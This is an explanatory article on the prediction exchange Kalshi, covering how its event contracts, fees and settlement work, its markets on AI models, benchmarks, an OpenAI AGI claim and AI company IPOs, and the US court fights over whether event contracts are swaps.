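# Kalshi and its markets on AI developments

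## What Kalshi is and how its contracts work

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade event contracts. An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1 on Kalshi, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. Most of the events are football games and other sporting events. Others involve elections, inflation figures or the weather, and some concern artificial intelligence, such as which company's model will lead a public ranking or when an AI company will first sell shares to the public. A contract's price moves with traders' opinion of how likely the event is, which is why people quote Kalshi's prices as forecasts.

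Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara, two financial analysts, founded Kalshi in 2018. In November 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates derivatives, licensed it as a designated contract market, an exchange that may list derivatives for the public. Trading opened in July 2021. The license puts Kalshi in the same legal category as the exchanges that list futures on wheat or oil. American bookmakers, by contrast, are regulated by state gambling authorities. Several states dispute Kalshi's classification, at least for its sports contracts.

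Investors valued Kalshi at $22 billion in May 2026. In late October it raised $1 billion at a $40 billion valuation from a group led by Wellington Management and Sequoia Capital, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (2026). Kalshi plans to spend part of the money on new products, including markets on the price of compute, the processing power that AI systems run on. Two weeks later it was already discussing another round at $65 billion, according to 金融界's *IPO前再融一轮！传Kalshi再启私募融资，估值冲至650亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report that relies on anonymous sources. Those talks had not produced a closed deal, so $40 billion remains the last firm valuation.

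### One trade, from order to payout

Kalshi keeps an order book, a running list of the prices at which traders are willing to buy and sell, rather than setting odds and taking the other side of every bet as a bookmaker does.

Suppose a trader, Ana, thinks an event is likely and orders 100 Yes contracts at 60 cents each. If nobody is selling at that price, her order waits in the order book. Then Ben, who doubts the event will happen, orders 100 No contracts at 40 cents each. The exchange can match the two orders because their prices add up to $1, which is what a Yes and a No contract together always pay. Ana pays $60 and Ben pays $40 to the clearing house, which holds traders' money and pays the winners. If the event happens, Ana collects the full $100, for a gain of $40. If it doesn't, Ben collects the $100, for a gain of $60.

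Both sides of a trade put up the most they could lose before the trade is made. With this full collateral, neither has to trust the other to pay, but large positions are expensive to hold. In September 2026, Kalshi's clearing house asked the CFTC to let a few large traders post less collateral on some contracts, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*.

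Ana can sell her contracts before the outcome is known. If good news raises the Yes price to 75 cents, she can sell them for $75 and make a $15 profit before fees, and the buyer takes over her claim. If the price drops to 45 cents, she can sell and limit her loss to $15.

Kalshi earns its money from fees on trades. In its fee schedule, *Trading Fees*, which it filed with the CFTC in 2022, the general formula is

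fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up,

where C is the number of contracts and P the price in dollars. InGame (2026), a trade publication on the gambling industry, gives the same rate in a guide it last checked on September 1, 2026. The fee falls on the taker, the trader whose order matches at once with one already waiting. In the example that is Ben, who pays 0.07 × 100 × 0.40 × 0.60 = $1.68. Had he been buying Yes at 60 cents, the sum would have been the same, because the formula treats P and 1 − P alike.

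The fee per contract peaks at 1.75 cents when the price is 50 cents and falls to 0.63 cents when the price is 90 cents. As a share of the money staked, the fee is 0.07 × (1 − P), where P is the price in dollars, so it is highest for long shots. It is close to 7% of the stake on a one-cent contract, 2.8% at 60 cents and 0.7% at 90 cents. A trader who sells early by accepting a waiting order pays a second fee.

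Ana is the maker because her order waited. On many markets she pays no fee. On the others, according to Kalshi's help page, *Fees*, makers pay only when the trade goes through, and fees on special events such as elections can differ. The maker formula that InGame reports is the same as the taker formula but with 0.0175 in place of 0.07, so Ana would pay 42 cents. It replaced a flat fee of a quarter of a cent per contract, which was a quarter of the stake on a one-cent bet.

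Traders can now buy some contracts in hundredths, under a rule change that took effect on January 26, 2026 (Kalshi's filing *Fractional shares*, 2026), and some prices include fractions of a cent, so an order's total may not be a whole number of cents. Under Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, the exchange rounds the fee up to the next hundredth of a cent. For customers who are not direct members, it then rounds the account balance down to a whole cent and refunds a cent each time the rounding on an order has added up to more than a cent.

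### Reading a price as a probability

A Yes contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so it is worth p dollars on average to a trader who believes the event has probability p. At a price of 60 cents, she expects to gain from buying it if p is above 60% and to lose if p is below. The reverse holds for a No contract at 40 cents. Traders who think the event is more than 60% likely therefore have a reason to buy Yes, which pushes the price of Yes up, and those who think it is less likely have a reason to buy No, which pushes the price of Yes down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances. Kalshi also treats the price as a probability in its fee schedule, where the "implied probability" is the price divided by $1.

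A contract's price only approximately matches the probability traders assign to the event, partly because of fees. With the taker fee, a Yes at 60 cents costs 61.68 cents and a No at 40 cents costs 41.68, so a trader who puts the probability between 58.3% and 61.7% has no reason to accept either price. The spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller accepts, widens that range. If the best buyer offers 52 cents and the best seller wants 66, the last trade at 60 cents may be hours old, and no order in the book would move the price toward 55 or 63.

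Thin markets make this worse, because one modest order can move the price and there may be nobody who cares enough to move it back. Kalshi appoints market makers, members who must quote prices in return for certain privileges, but this requirement doesn't mean they have a view about AI. The price can also stay below the probability traders assign to an outcome, because buying a contract ties up money. A buyer at 95 cents gains at most five cents, and if the outcome is a year away, a savings account may do as well.

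Like Kalshi, the forecasting website Metaculus produces probability estimates. Its users give probabilities directly and earn points for accuracy, without staking money. The site combines their forecasts into one figure for each question.

Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, is a prediction market that started out using cryptocurrency and now also runs a US exchange. In late October 2026, Polymarket was raising money at a valuation of about $21 billion, roughly half of Kalshi's, according to 董 in *估值半年翻倍！Kalshi完成10亿美元融资，最新估值400亿美元*.

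### Listing by self-certification

Kalshi can list a new contract without prior approval from the CFTC if it self-certifies the contract, which means declaring to the CFTC that it complies with the law. For example, on Friday, November 1, 2024, Kalshi submitted its *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) for a contract on the gap in ranking points between OpenAI's best language model and Google's. The listing date was the following Monday.

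Much of that filing is a template with blanks for the date, the number of points and the choice of "above", "below" or "between". Each way of filling in the blanks defines a strike, which is one tradable outcome within the market. The number of points could be anything from 0 to 10,000, so the filing covered thousands of possible contracts. It puts the contract in the category "Political Decision", which is odd for a contest between two technology companies and may be left over from an earlier filing.

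The public part of the filing sets the payout at $1, the price range at 1 to 99 cents and the largest position at $25,000 per member on each strike. Kalshi put its argument that the contract helps people manage risk in appendices for which it requested confidential treatment, so outsiders cannot assess it. In a separate filing that month, Kalshi argued for replacing fixed position limits on many contracts with "accountability levels", thresholds of possible loss above which the exchange may restrict a trader.

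The CFTC has since become stricter about forms of this kind. In 2026 it told exchanges not to submit "broad, template-style certifications" and to specify their data sources and calculation methods, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

### Deciding the outcome

Every contract names a settlement source (Kalshi's term is "Source Agency"), the publication or organization whose figures decide how the contract pays out. The contract also states a payout criterion, the set of results that count as Yes. At a fixed time on the expiration date, Kalshi takes the value that the source shows. If the value falls within the payout criterion, the outcome is Yes; otherwise it is No (Kalshi, 2025). For the OpenAI–Google contract, the time was 10:00 a.m. Eastern, payment was due by the following day, and later corrections by the source would not change the outcome.

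A contract is harder to settle when its source doesn't report a result or its wording doesn't fit what happened. Kalshi's standard contract terms let it open a review "at its sole discretion" before settlement, and determine the payouts itself if no value is available on the expiration date. Hard cases go to the Outcome Review Committee, a committee of Kalshi's board. The rulebook normally lets the full board overrule its committees, but makes an exception for this one. At least 35% of the board must be directors without material ties to the company, which gives some distance from management, though the committee is still part of the firm that wrote the contract.

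If an outcome is impossible to resolve, Kalshi can also settle at the last traded price, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. The guide also says there is no independent appeal or formal arbitration. The arbitration claim seems too broad, since the January 2025 rulebook has a chapter on arbitration, but a trader who thinks Kalshi misread an outcome still has to start by persuading Kalshi.

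In early 2026, Kalshi faced a dispute over a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by a given date. After Israeli airstrikes killed him, holders of Yes expected $1 per contract, but Kalshi does not allow contracts that pay out on a death. It halted trading on February 28, after about $21.7 million of volume, and settled the contract at the last price before he died. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, Kalshi filed an amendment on March 2 that wrote this treatment into its rules and lets the Outcome Review Committee set a fair value where needed. Kalshi conceded that its wording had been ambiguous and reimbursed users about $2.2 million.

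The episode complicates reading prices as probabilities, which assumes that a contract settles at either $1 or zero. If a contract may instead settle at an earlier market price or at a value that a committee chooses, traders are partly betting on how Kalshi will interpret its own rules.

### Size, and where AI fits in

Kalshi dominates the prediction market industry by volume. In one week of September 2026, it handled 80.5% of the $19.46 billion traded across prediction markets, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). 金融界 reports that Kalshi's monthly volume rose from $40 billion in August to nearly $100 billion in October.

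These figures are notional, meaning they count each contract at its full $1 payout regardless of what the buyer paid, and they can be very misleading. Much of the growth comes from parlays, contracts that pay only if several events all happen and that often cost very little. Parlays made up 61% of Kalshi's volume on the first full weekend of the football season, according to Ramsey and Gouker's *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (2026). On a record Saturday later that month, long-shot parlays made up 38% of the $3.01 billion total, though buyers staked only $4.1 million on them, according to Tupikova's *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (2026). That is about a third of a cent staked for every dollar of their reported volume.

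Kalshi also worked with about 500 institutions as of September, and they accounted for a quarter of volume excluding market makers. Institutional trading grew by 4,124% in six months, but an economist cited by Chernikova (2026) thinks parlays drove most of that growth too.

Taker volume, a more conservative measure that counts what takers pay for their contracts, was about $20.1 billion in November 2026. Sports made up 58% of it, down from 91% at the start of the year. Congressional elections were held that month, so some of the shift may be temporary.

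No reliable figure exists for the share of AI contracts, or of technology contracts as a group. They are part of the remaining 42%, about $8.4 billion, which also includes elections, economic data and much else. Kalshi's overall growth is therefore poor evidence that any particular AI contract is heavily traded. To judge that, a reader has to check the contract's own volume and spread.

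## Kalshi's contracts on AI models, benchmarks and companies

Kalshi's AI markets have broad titles, such as "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", but pay out on much narrower conditions. Informed traders price those conditions, so anyone who quotes a price as a forecast needs to know them.

### The top model

The Arena leaderboard, formerly called LMSYS Chatbot Arena or LMArena, is a public ranking of language models. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores on a scale like chess Elo ratings. A model that leads another by d points should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their direct contests, which is 64% for a 100-point lead and only 51.6% for an 11-point lead.

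The scores are estimated from a sample of votes, so each has a confidence interval. A model's "Rank (UB)" (upper bound) is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Models with overlapping intervals can therefore share first place. On November 16, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,526 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings, treated this as a tie. It also cautions that the ranking reflects users' preferences rather than absolute ability.

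A contract under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms pays if a named model is first by Rank (UB) at 10:00 a.m. Eastern on a stated date. Ties are broken by highest Arena score, then most votes, then earliest release.

Older contracts had stricter rules on ties. Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract paid if a company's model ranked first on any day before a deadline, but a tie for first did not count. Robinhood, a brokerage that offers event contracts from Kalshi and other exchanges, lists a similar rule on its page *Best AI at the end of 2025*, where a tie under Rank (UB) made every strike pay No.

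Polymarket's main contract is on companies. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), its December 2026 rules use Arena's rank and break ties first by Arena score, including unrounded values, and then by alphabetical order of company name. Polymarket checks at noon, two hours after Kalshi, so a new leader emerging between the two checks would change only Polymarket's result.

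Here is an invented leaderboard.

| Model | Company | Score shown | Unrounded score | Interval | Votes | Rank (UB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 | Zephyr | 1,520 | 1,520.3 | 1,512–1,528 | 9,000 | 1 |
| Wren Max | Alder | 1,520 | 1,519.8 | 1,515–1,525 | 21,000 | 1 |
| Wren Mini | Alder | 1,495 | 1,495.1 | 1,489–1,501 | 30,000 | 3 |

Heron 2 and Wren Max share first place because their intervals overlap. Under Kalshi's older rule, every strike pays No. Under the current rule, if Kalshi uses the displayed scores, the two models tie again and Wren Max wins on votes. If Kalshi uses unrounded scores, Heron 2 wins. The *TOPMODEL* terms don't specify which scores to use. Polymarket would use the unrounded scores and pay holders of Zephyr, the company behind Heron 2.

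If Kalshi had never listed Wren Max, all its strikes would settle No even under the current rule. This happens often. DeFi Rate found that every listed Kalshi contract settled No in July, September and October 2026. In October, Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models listed on Kalshi came first. Adding up Kalshi's prices for Google's models would therefore have understated Google's chances. Kalshi's contract on the LiveBench coding ranking has the same problem. All nine strikes pay nothing if an unlisted company wins, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Polymarket added an "Other" option to some of its model markets to deal with this, as shown in the rules reproduced on Accrue's page *Best AI model on May 8?*.

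Polymarket also attracts far more money. In October 2026 its market had $4.24 million of volume, against $96,867 for Kalshi's.

Both exchanges' December contracts use the leaderboard with style control removed. Style control is a statistical adjustment for features such as an answer's length and formatting, which can win votes regardless of content. Arena applies it by default, so a trader who checks the default leaderboard may be looking at the wrong ranking. Robinhood's *Best AI this week*, from July 2026, tells traders to check the "Remove Style Control" toggle. The *TOPMODEL* terms do not mention it.

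The style control setting can matter when the race is close. DeFi Rate reported that Carbon had 1,539 points on November 24 with style control removed, 11 more than Argon. A day earlier, IT之家 had reported 1,527 points and a lead of seven, probably from the default ranking. Polymarket has also offered contracts with style control on. The one in Accrue's *Top AI model on April 24?* was decided by score rather than rank, with ties going to the model whose name came first alphabetically.

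The contract on the gap between OpenAI's best model and Google's also uses Arena scores. Kalshi did not specify in the terms whether the gap is negative when Google leads. No threshold can be below zero, which suggests that only the size of the gap counts.

### Benchmark thresholds

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 academic questions in more than 100 subjects, some with images. According to Octagon AI, a research service that covers Kalshi's markets, one Kalshi contract pays if any language model scores at least 60% on the exam before December 31, 2026, with agi.safe.ai as the settlement source. That website belongs to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped create the exam. The site's dashboard showed a top score of 38.3%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on February 2, 2026, according to *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a question on the public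 forecasting site Good Judgment Open.

To reach 60%, a model has to answer about 1,500 questions correctly. This would show broad academic knowledge and an ability to reason through hard problems with known answers, but not that the model can run a research project or do a job. The contract also depends on the Center publishing the result. If a developer announces 65% in its own tests and the Center never lists the score, holders of Yes may get nothing.

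According to Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%*, Polymarket used a different source for a similar contract on Anthropic's Claude models: a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI. Scale AI and Kalshi's source may test different models, or test them at different times, so a score could count on one exchange and not on the other.

Contracts on a series of thresholds can show how likely traders think each range of outcomes is. Before the June 30, 2026 deadline, Polymarket's prices were about 100% for a Claude score of at least 35%, 23% for at least 45% and 4% for at least 55%. Subtracting each price from the one before it gives a 77% chance of a score from 35% up to 45% and a 19% chance of one from 45% up to 55%, which leaves a 4% chance of 55% or higher.

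The same subtraction is of little use on Kalshi when spreads are wide. In August 2026, the highest bid on one strike in its Humanity's Last Exam ladder was 4 cents and the lowest offer was 48 cents, so the midpoint of 26 cents was a poor estimate of what traders believed. Even a price that looks firm may reflect little money. When the 60% strike was priced at 87 cents, Octagon AI counted only 350 contracts traded, which could pay out at most $350.

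Kalshi also lists a contract on FrontierMath's open problems, research questions that mathematicians had not solved when the research group Epoch AI collected them. Solving one would produce new mathematics, whereas Humanity's Last Exam asks questions whose answers were already known. But the problems are a small selection, so the contract would not cover a breakthrough on any other problem.

### A claim of artificial general intelligence

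Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but there is no agreed test for it. Kalshi avoided this problem by listing a contract that pays out if OpenAI claims to have achieved AGI by a set date. The CFTC's *Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?* (2024) records the contract's certification on January 5, 2024, and classes it as a swap, which matters in the lawsuits over event contracts.

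The later title *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* is less accurate. According to the market page in Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, the contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the settlement source. OpenAI could announce this about a system that many researchers consider well short of AGI. It could also build AGI but avoid the term for legal or commercial reasons, and the contract would then pay No. An executive's offhand claim in an interview would be hard to judge, because the rule does not define an announcement.

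In April 2026, the contract's prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Taken as probabilities, these prices imply an 11% chance of an announcement during 2027 and an 18% chance during 2028 and 2029 together.

The 2030 price is the hardest to interpret because the money could stay locked up for more than three and a half years. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere could turn the 44 cents that a Yes costs into about 51 cents by the end of 2029. If the contract pays no interest, she should buy Yes only if she thinks the probability of an announcement is above about 51%, and No, at 56 cents, only if she thinks it is below about 35%. Traders whose estimates fall between those figures would have no reason to correct the price.

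### Company milestones

Other contracts cover particular decisions by AI companies. In late 2025, Robinhood displayed one on whether Meta would release Llama 5 before January. The outcome of such a contract depends on when a product is released and sometimes on its name. By November 2026, Meta's highest-ranked model on Arena was called Muse Wonder, so a contract on "Llama 5" could fail to cover a major new Meta model.

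In November 2024, Kalshi certified a contract on whether Bloomberg or OpenAI would report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had received an equity stake in OpenAI. Stock options and grants that depend on performance count as equity, but a stake held through an existing venture capital fund does not.

The contract on Elon Musk's lawsuit also has a title broader than its rule. Kalshi certified "Will Elon Musk win his lawsuit against OpenAI?" on March 4, 2024, four days after Musk sued. It resolves to Yes if the court grants any of the judgments Musk requested, even if he loses on most of his claims. An out-of-court settlement would end the contract, presumably with a No, even if OpenAI paid him a large sum.

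Kalshi's *OAIHARDWARE* terms offer strikes on the type of product that OpenAI's planned device with the designer Jony Ive will be, from smart glasses to implants. Several strikes can pay Yes if the device fits several categories. If OpenAI and Ive announce nothing by the deadline, all the strikes pay No. The terms are inconsistent about which product counts, because one clause refers to the first product "publicly released" and another to the first product "publicly announced". If OpenAI announced one device but released a different one first, the two clauses would refer to different products.

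Markets on computing prices are newer. In July 2026, Robinhood displayed contracts on the price of computing on Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. These are closer to ordinary commodity derivatives, and an AI company that rents many chips could use them to insure against a price rise. They are hard to interpret as forecasts of AI progress, because the price can rise when demand for AI grows or when a chip factory falls behind on production.

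### Anthropic's stock market flotation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confidentially filed a draft registration for an initial public offering (IPO) on June 1, 2026. Soon afterward, Kalshi's prices implied a 72% chance of an IPO announcement before October 1 and an 88% chance of one before November 1, according to Octagon AI.

Kalshi's year-end contract on an Anthropic IPO announcement required regulators to declare the registration effective, Anthropic to price the offering, or an exchange to assign a ticker, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026). A confidential filing did not count. The contract with a November 1 deadline traded near zero for much of October. On October 19, the year-end contract stood at 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026). The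 figures came from CNBC, which disclosed that it owns a minority stake in Kalshi.

Anthropic filed its public registration on October 26, priced its shares at $83 and began trading on November 19, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%* (Duprey, 2026). Under the rules EconoTimes describes, the pricing resolved the year-end contract to Yes. A trader who bought at 75 cents on October 19 would have gained 25 cents, or about 23.7 cents after the standard taker fee. A trader who paid 88 cents in June for the contract with a November 1 deadline would have lost the full 88 cents, because Anthropic went public after that date.

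The OpenAI contracts moved even further. On June 2, the chance of an OpenAI IPO by year-end was 86% on Kalshi and 71% on Polymarket, and later that month it had fallen to 64% and 53%, according to the data site Dune. By October 19, it was down to 3% on Kalshi. The exchanges' figures in June probably differed partly because Kalshi's contract pays when an IPO is announced, while Polymarket's appears to pay only once the shares are listed.

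Polymarket also had a market on Anthropic's value at the end of its first trading day. On November 4, the favorite was the $1.5–1.75 trillion bracket, at about 66%, according to Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*. By the morning of November 19, that bracket had fallen to 25.7%, and the $1.25–1.5 trillion bracket had risen to 62%.

The method of counting shares helps explain the shift. Polymarket multiplies the closing price by the shares outstanding, which gave about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. A fully diluted count, which includes shares that employees and others may still receive, gave about $1.5 trillion. The stock closed 17% above the offer price, at a value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Polymarket's method puts that close at about $1.29 trillion, one or two brackets lower, so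 a trader who bet on the reported value would have lost.

### Who can influence the outcome

Some contracts give traders a reason to influence the outcome they are betting on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays if Bitcoin's price rises over a five-minute window. A trader can buy the contract, then buy Bitcoin just before the window closes to push its price above its starting level.

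After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each close. The price then partly reversed, which suggests the trades did not reflect news about Bitcoin. In the windows the study classed as manipulated, a side with at least a 90% chance shortly before the close lost 34% of the time when someone pushed the Bitcoin price against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. The study identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, based on their profits, and found that they made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows.

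In August, Polymarket began settling contracts using an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after.

Kalshi's top-model contract also settles on a single reading, at 10:00 a.m. An average over several days would make a brief attempt to manipulate the votes less effective. Suppose a model has won 5,500 of 10,000 votes against opponents of fixed strength. Raising its score by four points, the gap between Carbon and Argon on November 16, would take about 130 extra wins. A new model with the same win rate but 1,000 votes would need about 13. Manipulation is harder in practice because the voter must recognize the model behind an anonymous answer and Arena can discard suspicious votes.

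Traders have little to gain from this while Kalshi's monthly volume is around $100,000. AI companies have a stronger motive, because first place is good publicity. Arena also has a commercial interest in the industry it ranks. Its paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin 2026). There is no evidence here that payment affects the rankings, but Arena decides how to count votes and when to list a new model. Kalshi's terms exclude revisions made after a contract expires, but not a change of method the day before. The July 2026 contract on Robinhood barred employees of the settlement source and anyone with material inside information from trading.

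Kalshi reportedly uses a tool based on Anthropic's Claude when it settles contracts, and ChatGPT reportedly displays Kalshi's odds. Both links create potential conflicts of interest, since Kalshi lists contracts on Anthropic and OpenAI. The risk is small when settlement means copying a number from a leaderboard, but larger when a person or a Claude-based tool has to judge whether an ambiguous statement from OpenAI amounts to announcing AGI.

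## The legal fights over event contracts

Kalshi's right to offer contracts nationwide, including those on AI, depends largely on how the Commodity Exchange Act, the federal law on derivatives, defines a swap. The act gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps that trade on the exchanges it licenses. If an event contract is a swap, state gambling law probably doesn't apply to it. If it is only a bet, Kalshi needs a gambling license in each state that issues them and can't legally offer the contract in states that don't.

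### The statute

The act started as a 1922 law against manipulation of grain futures. For years, exchanges needed federal approval for each new contract. Congress dropped that requirement in 2000 and let exchanges certify new contracts themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*.

The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis, added swaps to the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010. The disputed part of its six-part definition of a swap covers a contract whose payment depends on whether, or how far, an event occurs, as long as the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Dodd-Frank also barred ordinary people from trading swaps except on a licensed exchange. The Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), an appeals ruling against Kalshi, sets out both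 provisions.

Another provision, the special rule, lets the CFTC bar an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity illegal under federal or state law, or something similar. In 2011 the agency turned this case-by-case power into a flat ban, Regulation 40.11. Self-certification weakened the ban in practice, because a contract can keep trading unless the CFTC objects. This allowed Kalshi to build its sports business on contracts that the regulation, read literally, prohibited.

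### Control of Congress

Kalshi's first big case was against the CFTC. In June 2023, Kalshi submitted contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC refused them that September, reasoning that betting on an election is gaming and that the contracts also involved unlawful activity because many states ban election betting.

Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington vacated the ban, as City Journal recounts. She held that gaming means playing games or betting on them, and that an election is not a game. She also held that whether a contract involves unlawful activity depends on what the contract is about, not on whether trading it resembles something a state forbids. Elections are legal, so a contract on an election does not involve unlawful activity. The CFTC's reading would have covered nearly every event contract,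 because many states restrict betting on uncertain events of any kind.

The CFTC asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend the ruling while it appealed. The court refused in October 2024 because the agency had not shown that the contracts would cause irreparable harm. In *Bad Bets*, Saunders (2026) treats that refusal as the start of the present fight because it let Kalshi offer election contracts a month before a presidential election. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, so no appeals court ever decided whether Cobb was right.

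### Sports and the states

Kalshi added sports contracts in January 2025. Before then, according to City Journal, no state, tribe or gambling company had mounted a significant legal challenge to it. In March 2025, Nevada's gaming regulator told Kalshi to stop offering sports and election contracts in the state, and New Jersey's regulator said Kalshi's sports contracts needed a state license. Kalshi sued both states, relying on preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law.

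Kalshi argues that sports contracts fit the definition of a swap because the result of a game affects ticket sales, advertising and bars' takings, and so has potential economic consequences. It also argues that Congress would have had little reason to put gaming on the special rule's list if a gaming contract could never be a swap. On this view, Congress left the CFTC to decide which gaming contracts are acceptable. Kalshi's litigation chief, Jovy Dedaj, made that point against the Ninth Circuit, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Hands States Victory in Prediction Market Jurisdiction Fight*. The CFTC, which now supports Kalshi, adds that an exchange cannot give traders across the country impartial access, as its rules require, if each state sets its own terms. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Argues for Federal Preemption of State Gambling Law* summarizes that argument.

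In *When Is a Sports Bet Not a Sports Bet?*, Kalshi's co-founder Mansour (2026) argues instead that regulation should follow market structure, since an exchange, unlike a sportsbook, does not profit when its customers lose. This may be a good reason to regulate the two differently, but it does little to settle the lawsuits, because the disputed part of the definition concerns the event and its consequences, not who takes the other side of the contract.

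The states rely on context. A brief against Kalshi in the *2026 Membership Book* points out that the neighboring parts of the definition concern financial instruments. In response to the argument from the special rule, it argues that a contract on the price of Super Bowl tickets could be a swap and still involve gaming, so the word "gaming" has a use even if bets on the game itself are not swaps. DeFi Rate's *Sports Prediction Market Fight Gets First Supreme Court Filing* reports that New Jersey's solicitor general, Jeremy Feigenbaum, warned that Kalshi's reading would federalize a multibillion-dollar industry "at the expense of every state law in the country".

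The rule that the public may trade swaps only on a licensed exchange also supports the states' position. If every bet on a game is a swap, every ordinary sportsbook has been breaking federal law since Dodd-Frank took effect. It seems unlikely that Congress intended this, and nobody seems to have noticed the implication at the time.

### Three appeals rulings

On April 6, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled 2–1 for Kalshi. It upheld a preliminary injunction that stops New Jersey from enforcing its gambling law against Kalshi while the case continues. The majority held that sports event contracts are swaps and that federal law preempts the state's restrictions on them.

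The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, California and other western states, reached the opposite conclusion on August 28. All three judges agreed that Nevada could enforce its law against the sports contracts. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion opens with advertising in which Kalshi called itself "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states". *Ninth Circuit win for Nevada over Kalshi* (Gentry, 2026) reports that Nelson conceded that the definition of a swap, at its broadest, might cover sports contracts, but thought this was not the best reading in context. According to *Hedge or Bet*, by the law firm Proskauer, the court distinguished an event from its outcome and worried that Kalshi's reading of the definition had no limit.

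The opinion's second ground was that even if Congress meant the CFTC to judge gaming contracts one by one, Regulation 40.11 banned them, so Kalshi's self-certification was unlawful. Judge Kenneth Lee relied on this ground in a separate opinion. According to the law firm Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps*, the special rule gave him "pause" because it seems to let the CFTC choose whether to ban gaming contracts, and he thought some unusual sports contracts might be swaps. He saw no need to decide these questions while the regulation stood.

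The Third and Ninth Circuits agree that states cannot regulate swaps on a licensed exchange, but they disagree about what counts as a swap. In a companion ruling on Robinhood, the Ninth Circuit (2026) held that sports contracts are not transactions in "excluded commodities" either, which closed another route to federal protection.

On September 25 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio and Tennessee, again on a narrow reading of "swap", according to *Two Circuits Just Disagreed About What a Swap Is* (Gayed, 2026). The court had hinted at this in April, when it refused Kalshi an injunction and called the preemption arguments "largely in equipoise (if not favoring Ohio)". A trial court in Tennessee had earlier agreed with Kalshi.

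More rulings are likely. The Fourth Circuit heard Maryland's case on May 7 and questioned both sides hard about the swap definition, according to Law360's *Where the Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands* (2026). *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026) counted three divided circuits as of November 9, and the Fourth was not among them. Kalshi has also appealed to the Second Circuit after losing before federal judges in New York and Connecticut, Fortune (2026) reports.

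### Prosecutions and the Supreme Court

Some states have moved beyond warning letters. Arizona was the first to bring criminal charges against Kalshi. The federal government then sued Arizona and on May 5 won an injunction, the first it had obtained itself in these disputes. In late October, the CFTC sued to stop Utah from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies, according to Vladeck. In Michigan, a state court ordered Kalshi to stop all sports betting or pay $120,000 a day. Kalshi's acceptance of customers under 21, the minimum age at licensed bookmakers there, seems to have swayed the judge, according to Gambling and the Law's *Why Congress and the Courts Should But Won't Outlaw Futures Prediction Markets*.

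On September 2, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take its case (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia supported the request (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). By November 9 the Court had three petitions from two of the appeals cases. Garman argues in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions* that one of them would not let the justices reach express preemption, the question of whether the act's own text displaces state law. Taking only that petition would leave part of the dispute unresolved.

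Vladeck thinks the Court will have to step in, perhaps this term. To decide a case this term, it would normally have to accept one by about January, and the decision would come by the summer of 2027.

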